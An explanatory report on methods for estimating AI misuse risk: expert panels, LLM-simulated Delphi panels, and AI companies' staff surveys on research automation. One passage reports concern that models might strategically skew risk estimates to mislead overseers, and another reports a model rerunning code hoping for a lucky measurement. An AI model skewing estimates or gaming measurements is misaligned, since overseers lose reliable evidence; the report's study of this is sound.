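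Fifty estimates is a lot to ask for, given that Hemming and colleagues advise at most 15 to 20 questions a day when experts meet in person. One expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor. Another gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline. An expert should usually give a wider range when their estimate is further from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

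To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Because each draw uses only one expert, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high results. Mixing experts' answers within a draw would partly cancel their optimism and pessimism, making the range of results too narrow.

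For quantities such as damage, the modellers used a PERT distribution, which runs from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*, with a peak at *m* and a mean of

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

If the damage is most likely to be $20,000 but could be anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000, the PERT mean is about $32,000. A triangular distribution with the same three values has a mean of about $43,000. PERT puts less weight on extreme values, and it rules out anything above the maximum, *b*. That is risky for damage per attack, because a few very large losses may make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately.

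The simulated totals for the ransomware scenario varied widely. With AI, the average yearly damage was above the interquartile range (the middle half of the results) because a minority of very high values raised it. If the totals were log-normally distributed, an average that high would require the upper end of the 90% interval to be at least 85 times the lower end. The range also widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because the experts had never seen such a system in use. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

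Their models estimate how much harm AI adds, not how much a safety measure removes, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. If *B* is the yearly harm without AI, *U* the harm with full access and *a* that chance, then

expected harm = *B* + *a* × (*U* − *B*).

Suppose *B* is $100 million and *U* is $250 million. A classifier that cuts *a* from 90% to 30% prevents $90 million of harm a year. If most of the blocked attackers switch to another company's model, *a* might fall only to 80%, and the classifier would prevent $15 million a year. Red-teaming can't show how many attackers would switch, so experts have to judge it.

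### How errors multiply

Suppose an attack has three steps, with true chances of success of 40%, 50% and 20%. The chance that all three succeed is 4%. An expert who has read too many alarming reports overestimates each chance by a quarter and says 50%, 62.5% and 25%. Each answer looks reasonable, but their product is 7.8%, almost twice the true value.

Independent errors would partly cancel. The table gives the typical error of the product when the typical error of each step is a factor of 1.25:

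| Number of factors | Same error in every factor | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 1.95 times | 1.47 times |
| 10 | 9.3 times | 2.0 times |

The ransomware model has ten factors, so a shared bias that would hardly matter in one answer could make the total wrong by a factor of nine. Experts who have all followed the same news about AI will probably share some bias, and adding more of them to the panel won't remove it.

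A stepwise model estimates a measure's relative effect more reliably than its absolute effect. If a measure halves the chance of the first step, it halves the product, however wrong the other two estimates are. In the example, the biased expert is right that the measure halves the harm, but her figures imply that it prevents 3.9 successful attacks per 100 attempts when it actually prevents two. Analysts can therefore use the model with more confidence to compare measures than to estimate the total harm each one prevents.

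Multiplying the average chance of success at each step also gives the wrong answer when success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest pass each step 20% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The true figure is 26%, because 80% of those who pass the first step are skilled. The correct calculation multiplies 50% for the first step, 68% for the second among those who passed the first, and 76% for the third among those who passed the first two.

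Murray and colleagues rightly ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded, but an expert who answers 50 such questions may easily slip back into picturing an average attacker. Anterola and colleagues also define each step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps, but they acknowledge that their model leaves out correlations between stages and does not adjust for attackers' skill. They chose their input values themselves, for illustration, and want elicited estimates and better data to replace them.

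A critic of the SaferAI models argued that asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate. If AI makes an attack much more profitable, many more people will attempt it, and companies that lose too much money will improve their defences. The models hold defences constant and treat the factors as independent, whereas an expert asked about the total can allow for both reactions. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single question about the total lets each expert imagine a different scenario. They also cited studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, in which breaking a quantity into parts produced better judgements. The critic was unconvinced by the argument that experts agree more on narrow questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with the model.

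A model that breaks an estimate into parts can help an analyst find out what experts disagree about, though agreement on the parts doesn't validate the model. The analyst can also ask the experts to estimate the total directly. If their estimate is five times the model's, the analyst can ask them what the model has left out.

### Biological attacks

Cybersecurity estimates can draw on at least some record of past attacks. Anterola and colleagues tried the same kind of model for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate.

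*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how much AI could raise the risk of bioterrorism. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the practical side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates with about 10,000 expected deaths per year. If these are the extra deaths, the average epidemic would kill about two million people. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, but all their forecasts were highly uncertain.

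The lack of past attacks can rule out very high estimates, as Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper, but it can't do much more. Fifty years without an attack on this scale would be unlikely if the yearly chance were above about 6%, but ruling out a yearly chance of 0.3% in the same way would take about 1,000 years without one. Waiting for new evidence won't help much either, because the chance of seeing no attack over ten years is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

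The most detailed estimates of what safeguards achieve come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them directly for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, but defined the scenarios much more precisely than Saeri and colleagues did.

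| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include measures by AI companies against jailbreaks and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or almost 90%. This reduction would prevent 850 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, and 17,000 if each killed two million. The assumed size of an epidemic therefore matters as much to the final result as the elicited probabilities.

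These are also differences between medians, and the median expert may be a different person in each row. Suppose three experts lower their estimates from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 5% to 0.1%. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, although two of the three think the safeguards barely help. An analyst should calculate each expert's reduction first and then summarise the reductions.

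The scenario about the virologists has since come true. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. If people had followed the conditional forecast, their risk estimate would have risen towards 1.5%. In a later survey of 77 people, the median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The later survey had different respondents, and companies may have improved their safeguards since the first one. But people may also find a capability more alarming when they imagine it than when it arrives, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a conditional forecast predicts what experts will later believe.

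### Experts, forecasters and a trial

In the 2025 study, the generalist forecasters and the experts expected AI to raise the risk by about the same amount. But Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally expected catastrophic biological events to be less likely than biosecurity experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of catastrophe and the experts 0.85%.

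The later survey allowed a rare comparison with a measured result. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

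| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to both success rates, the virologists' were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' lay in between. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the groups kept this order more than three-quarters of the time.

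An analyst estimating uplift cares more about the difference AI makes than about either success rate. The superforecasters don't look better than the virologists at estimating that difference. Their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The trial provides little evidence about which is closer, because only about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so even a doubling is possible. Jackson and colleagues likewise consider it an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

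The forecasters also underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other. In the first, they expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test. In the second, they expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Raising every estimate of AI's effect to correct the first mistake would have made the second worse. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence of how much today's models would help.

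After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Opinions also became more similar, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts too, so they may have partly influenced each other. Estimates had varied widely in the first survey, where the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

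Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial produced different results. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These answers roughly fit a simple model in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk don't depend on novices' success rate, and the rest, which is 0.1 points at a 5% success rate, grows in proportion to it. The model gives 0.7% and 1.2% for the two higher success rates. The fit shows that the medians are consistent with each other but doesn't show that they are accurate. An analyst can still use the model to turn a trial result into an estimate of a safeguard's effect. For example, a safeguard that cut the success rate by four-fifths, from 25% to 5%, would cut the risk by a little over half, from 0.7% to 0.3%.

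### Experts who favour the measures they rate

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its experts from biosecurity think tanks and from workshops on AI and biosecurity. People in these circles often campaign for DNA screening, and those who have done so for years are unlikely to call it useless. The institute reports that the superforecasters also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. They were chosen for their forecasting record and had less reason to favour screening, so advocacy probably doesn't fully explain the experts' estimate.

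Experts in a field don't always favour regulating it, either. RAND's specialists were most sceptical of the strictest measures, perhaps because they understood the practical difficulties, or because some of them disliked regulation. Romanosky and colleagues found that scepticism grew over the rounds, but this fits either explanation, since discussion can spread a political attitude as easily as a good argument.

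Refusals to take part can bias a panel too. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues invited, 34 did not take part. Some were probably just busy, but others may have thought the questions impossible to answer, and their absence would make the panel look more confident than the field is. An analyst can ask people who decline for their reason and a single rough estimate. The analyst can also ask each panellist, before the first round, whether they have publicly supported or opposed the measure, and report the two groups separately, as with company insiders and outsiders.

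## Using language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow to run and hard to recruit. SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts needed about eight weeks to estimate one ransomware scenario, and its nine scenarios together require thousands of estimates. Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop on AI risk modelling that few people know both a threat and AI well, and that participants thought a meaningful estimate requires both. Some analysts have therefore started asking language models to simulate experts.

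### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models for every role in a Delphi study:

1. The analyst writes a *persona*, a short description of an imaginary expert, for each of five panellists. Their cybersecurity panel has a specialist in detecting intrusions, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
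2. The model receives each persona separately, with the question and the evidence a human panel would get.
3. Each simulated expert gives an estimate and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.
4. The model then acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a number.
5. Each simulated expert reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate.
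6. The analyst averages the final estimates with equal weights.

Lorenz and Fritz put SaferAI's ransomware questions to a simulated panel run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The simulated panel finished in 11 minutes and cost $11, while the human panel cost about $10,000. The $11 doesn't include building the scenario, gathering the evidence or writing the questions, which SaferAI had already done.

Because each run takes little time or money, the analyst can remove one piece of evidence and ask all the questions again, as often as necessary. The analyst can also choose whether a simulated expert sees its own earlier answers. Hiding them prevents anchoring but may make the answers inconsistent.

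### Three tests

Nobody knows the true chance that an AI-assisted attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. They ran panels on GPT-5.1 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

In the first test, they hid one published benchmark result and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results. For example, the panel saw how 15 AI agents had scored on Cybench and estimated the score of a sixteenth. The second test repeated this with less evidence, down to bare numbers without the names or descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. In the paper's first version, from February 2026, the correlations between estimated and actual results were:

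| Benchmark | Opus 4.1, all evidence | GPT-5.1, all evidence | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.94 | 0.92 | About 0.82 |
| Cybench | 0.95 | 0.87 | Near zero or negative |
| CyberGym (1,507 software flaws to exploit) | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

The panels used the evidence. On Cybench, most of the improvement came from knowing which AI model each agent ran on, but on BountyBench the numbers alone were nearly enough. Averaging the other agents' scores on the same type of task there gives a correlation of 0.79.

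For the other two benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz compare the panels with the average of the remaining agents' scores. This comparison means little, because the average has a correlation of −1 with the hidden score by construction: hiding a higher score always leaves a lower average.

The estimates were close to the true scores as well as correlated with them. In a later version of the paper, the average error on Cybench was under five percentage points for both models. But accurate best guesses don't show that the panel's ranges are wide enough. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware, for which no such table exists.

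When Lorenz and Fritz also gave a GPT-5.1 panel measurements from after 2018, its median estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels fell by about 20%. They don't claim that 20% was the right amount. An analyst should also try adding an irrelevant fact, which shouldn't change a good panel's estimate.

The third test compared simulated panels with human ones. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had run two panels of cybersecurity experts for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The experts estimated the chance that someone would successfully develop malware with help from an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. Without AI, the chance was 25%.

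The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, which Lorenz and Fritz present as closer agreement than that between the two human panels. But this means GPT-5.1 differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points. Opus 4.1 was typically 12.8 points above the first panel, which was the higher of the two, so it was roughly 29 points above the second. The test can't show that either model was accurate unless we know which human panel was right.

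Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. The experts pointed out that one task had taken a long time without being very hard, which the models apparently missed. The experts put the chance of success at 30–39%, while the models put it at 51–61%.

### The ransomware scenario

SaferAI also simulated its ransomware panel, using five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

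The risk model multiplies these quantities, so halving three of them cuts the total harm to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their uncertainty didn't grow steadily as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable system, even though the prompt specified that it could do everything the weaker one could.

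In two other scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against a large company, the simulated estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce harm. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to the shape of the estimated ranges. Suppose damage without AI is most likely $20,000 but averages about $32,000 because it could be as high as $100,000. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $22,000 but narrows the range to $15,000 to $30,000, the mean drops to about $22,000, so the modelled harm falls even though the expert thinks AI makes a typical attack worse.

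One might conclude that simulated experts are too cautious and scale their estimates up. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the same scenario with other models shows why that wouldn't work. These are the panels' final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task in the study:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
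| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attackers × attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates imply about 30% fewer attacks than the humans' estimates, and Opus 4.1's imply 13 times as many. The risk an analyst reports would therefore depend heavily on which model they chose.

The written reasons don't help to choose between the two simulated panels. Both mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates differed more than sixfold. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model sort 1,862 written reasons, from humans and simulated experts, by 11 patterns of reasoning. The patterns explained only 1.8% more of the variation in the estimates than the panel and the question did.

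### Five personas are not five experts

Unlike human experts, who differ in training and experience, five personas run on the same model share everything it learned. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates changed by an average of only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, so the specialists' supposed expertise apparently added little.

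If the errors of any two simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five answers makes the typical error about 4% smaller than that of a single answer, and averaging a thousand makes it about 5% smaller. The true correlation is unknown, but a panel run on one model is probably best treated as one expert. The spread of the panel's answers does not measure how uncertain the estimate is.

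A shared interpretation of a question can dominate a panel's answers, as a question about ransoms shows. SaferAI's worksheet stated that in attacks without AI, 30% of victims pay a ransom, averaging $550,000. SaferAI asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, which taken literally is 30% × $550,000 = $165,000. The modellers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered that question.

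In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the fifth persona started from $550,000, as intended, and estimated $575,000 with some help from AI. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, that persona cut its figure to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The fifth persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and correctly explained why the other estimates were lower.

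Simulated experts also refer to the rest of the panel much more often than people do. The human experts mentioned the panel's average or feedback in 0.6% of their written reasons, compared with 46% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for Opus 4.1. Since only the second round included feedback, the models probably mentioned it in almost every second-round answer. Murray and colleagues dropped the second round from their own simulations because it made little difference to the quality of the estimates. An analyst who runs a second round should keep the first-round answers and check whether a minority had a good reason to disagree.

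Running the panel on models from several companies would be more useful than inventing more personas. Jackson and colleagues likewise rank comparing models above comparing prompts as a research priority. But models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate experience.

### Costs that nobody published

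A language model can't recall how many hours a team spent on a classifier if its training data contained no record of those hours. If an analyst asks anyway, the model will probably produce a believable number based on similar projects. The analyst should record that number as a judgement about a typical project, not as a recollection.

Models can be unreliable even about published figures. Lorenz and Fritz asked GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 for agents' Cybench scores without supplying any other results. The answers were wrong by 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points on average, about four and three times the errors when the panels had the evidence. These larger errors suggest that the panels in the first test weren't just repeating memorised scores, but they are also a reason to be wary of using a model as an archive.

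Giving a language model the persona of the engineer who led the project wouldn't help. Lorenz and Fritz cite an earlier study in which researchers tried and failed to create "digital twins" of particular experts. A model can help with the project's calendars, invoices and code history, for example by adding up the hours and listing weeks with no entries. The engineers can then try to remember what happened in those weeks.

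### Does a model have a stake in the answer?

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that simulated experts are new and have little evidence to support them. Others found the high correlations with human estimates promising, and participants were strongly interested in testing whether models could stand in for people. Jackson and colleagues add that agreement with humans doesn't establish accuracy when the human groups disagree with each other, and that a model's estimates depend on its training data. Policymakers may also distrust an automated estimate even if it is as accurate as a human one.

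Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems. They suggest that more capable models might bias their estimates strategically. A model would do this only if it had goals beyond answering the question and misleading people about the risk served those goals. It would also have to recognise that its estimate could affect a decision about AI, and be able to shift the number without anyone noticing.

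A model could still be biased without having any goals. Its developer trains it and has a commercial interest in how risky AI appears, so training could push its estimates toward what suits the developer, even by accident. The ransomware results don't show a consistent push. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated lower quantities than the human experts and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated much higher ones, though both come from Anthropic. The two studies used different prompts, so this is only weak evidence against a consistent bias.

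Seed questions would catch a model that is bad at estimating, but they might miss a strategic bias, because a biased model could still answer harmless questions accurately. A company shouldn't rely on a model for estimates that will help decide whether the company may release that model.

### Where simulated experts help

Simulated experts are well suited to testing questions before a human panel sees them. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question to specify victims who pay, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000. The test exposed an ambiguity in a question that nine experts had already answered, and it took only a few dollars' worth of computing. If the personas' estimates differ by a factor of three, the analyst should check whether they rest on different readings of the question. Similar estimates don't prove that a question is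 clear, since they may all rest on the same misreading.

Language models can also draft questions, suggest steps missing from a model of an attack, and show which evidence changes an estimate most. Lorenz and Fritz propose that human experts estimate the most important quantities and language models estimate the rest. This is reasonable for an input that could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision. An error that large in the number of attackers usually would change the decision, and the language models' estimates of that number differed by more than a factor of six.

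Murray and colleagues had one cybersecurity expert review all the simulated estimates for implausible values. One reviewer can catch an absurd number but will probably miss a modest bias shared by all the estimates. A safer check is to have a few human experts estimate a random sample of the same quantities without seeing the simulated answers. If the two sets differ widely, the analyst should treat the remaining simulated estimates as placeholders until human estimates replace them.

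## Staff surveys in AI companies' risk reports, and outside review of them

AI companies employ people who know both AI and its dangers, so they can find them more easily than outside analysts can. Anthropic has asked its own researchers whether a new Claude model could do their work, and has used the answers to judge how risky the model is.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Past that point, each model could help build the next one faster, which would leave people less time to find out whether the next one is safe.

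### When the tests stopped helping

Anthropic used to rely on automated tests of research skill. In one, a model has to make a piece of code run faster, and the company estimates that an expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. A model that fails such tests probably can't automate research, but one that passes may still be a poor researcher, because real projects rarely come with a clear score.

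Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, reports a 399-fold speed-up on that test. Mythos Preview cleared the company's thresholds on all but one of its tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves it with weaker evidence, such as reports from internal users, which it calls inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable.

The tests were already no longer useful in February 2026, when Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company published a risk report in which it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

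### Sixteen employees and one question

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 employees chose an answer other than the lowest, which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its published summary was "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

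One of the five had never given a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different question, but METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest", which the company had left out of its description of the software improvements.

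Even the corrected result gives little information about the size of the risk, because an employee who thinks the chance is 45% has to tick the same box as one who thinks it is 0.5%. Anthropic would have published the same result if all 15 had believed the chance was 40%, which is not a very low chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months. METR considered this a significant problem and recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

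METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because developers in its 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI saved them time. It was especially sceptical that employees could judge what a new model would be able to do with better software, since they might have used the model only briefly.

The survey's wording may have made the model look less capable. The title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name at the time for a stricter level of safeguards, and employees read in the opening line that their answers were a main input on whether that level applied. The table with the key question covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. An employee who read this knew which answer the company expected and that a different answer might trigger the stricter safeguards. METR rated the wording a minor issue and recommended a neutral version.

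It also rated the follow-up a minor issue, since it saw no sign in the summaries it received that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. However, following up only the worrying answers biases the result even without pressure. Suppose four of 16 employees believe that a model qualifies, and a quarter of each group, believers and doubters, misread the question and tick the wrong answer. Six people then say yes, three believers and three doubters. If the company talks only to those six and clears up every misunderstanding, it ends with three yes answers, instead of the correct four it would get by talking to everyone. The one-sided follow-up is still closer to the truth here than no follow-up, but it can only make the model look safer.

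A sample of 16 is also small. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers thought the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. METR was probably right to call this minor too, because with the same answer options, even 160 employees could have told the company only whether they put the chance above or below 50%.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

Two of METR's objections went beyond the survey. The first was that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people choose the direction. The second concerned Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

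METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field. Anthropic had also shared private information, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the published report.

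Agreement between two organisations can therefore be weaker evidence for a method than it seems. Someone who read only that METR agreed might conclude that a small staff survey is a sound way to rule out dangerous abilities, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence. It is worth checking whether the reviewer of an estimate found the method convincing or reached the same answer by another route.

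METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to exclude a veto. If a company can veto publication, readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews it has blocked.

### The survey on Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it published the original answers without doing so.

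Publishing the raw answers is an improvement because readers can decide how far to discount them and can roughly compare the surveys. Five of 16 people (31%) gave worrying first answers about Opus 4.6. If the five worrying answers in the Mythos survey came from different people, the share there was 28%, although Mythos Preview was a much more capable model. The surveys were probably too small, or the question too vague, to detect the change.

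Anthropic used the survey only as supporting evidence. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because employees had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The official responsible for the company's safety policy made this judgement after talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic considers the decision informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders.

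The company did publish some of the failures behind it. In one session the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising some code, mostly rerunning the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Such examples show outsiders what employees mean by poor judgement, but not how often it occurs.

### From fourfold productivity to less than a doubling

In a separate poll, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. METR describes it as a Slack poll of 130 people. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x.

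Anthropic estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than a factor of two, despite a fourfold gain in productivity. It reasons that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and making people more productive doesn't provide more of it. The company believes the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, to double the pace of progress.

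Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both numbers. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses a model that an analyst can write as

acceleration = ⅔ × *U*^*e* + ⅓.

Here *U* is how many times faster AI makes employees at everything they do, and *e* measures how much research depends on labour rather than on computing for experiments. In the model, two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which faster researchers can speed up, and a third comes from larger training runs, which they can't. Redwood uses 0.55 as its central value for *e* but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

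| Exponent *e* | Acceleration if *U* = 1.55 | Acceleration if *U* = 4 | *U* needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

With the highest exponent, a fourfold gain would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. A doubling would require a 40-fold gain only if *e* were about 0.25, just below the range that Redwood finds plausible. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it has evidence for such a low exponent.

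Redwood doubts that the gain was fourfold. Its own low-confidence guess is 1.55, and it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, Anthropic may have overestimated the productivity gain and underestimated its effect on progress. These errors would partly cancel, and the conclusion that progress had not doubled would still hold. An analyst who reused only one of the two numbers would repeat its error without the other error to offset it.

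Part of the disagreement may come from the word "productivity", which Redwood says respondents could interpret in several ways. For example, AI might be as useful as making every employee work four times as fast, or as useful as hiring three more people like each of them. The first is worth much more, because quadrupling the staff doesn't make work that has to be done in sequence go four times as fast. An employee might also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four weeks without AI. Anthropic did not publish the question it asked.

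### Asking who made the discovery

Anthropic also used staff recollection to explain why its models had been improving faster. The company combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index. Leading up to Mythos Preview, this index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Earlier AI models might have caused the acceleration by helping with the research.

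Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. It reports that they made these advances without significant help from the less capable AI models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence on the cause, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details of the research are secret. It shared some of those details with outside reviewers.

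These interviews asked researchers whether the work would have succeeded without AI. People who are proud of a discovery may understate the help they had, and the company would prefer to find that AI has not crossed its threshold. But the models available at the time were weaker, which makes a small AI contribution more plausible. The researchers' saved conversations with AI models and the dated history of their code would be better evidence than either of these considerations.

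Anthropic seems to have used such evidence in the opposite case. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reviewing the whole timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

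These corrections are evidence that first impressions can exaggerate what AI has done. But Anthropic concedes that it investigated only claims that AI had contributed a lot. It would not have given the same scrutiny to a discovery that everyone credited to a person, even if an AI model had suggested the key step. A fairer check would trace a random sample of recent advances through the records.

Anthropic also argued that the faster progress came from models older than Mythos Preview and so could not show what the new model would do. Redwood replied that if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up more.

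### Value against speed

METR's survey of technical workers shows how much the wording of a productivity question matters. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more value it let them produce. METR defined value as whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

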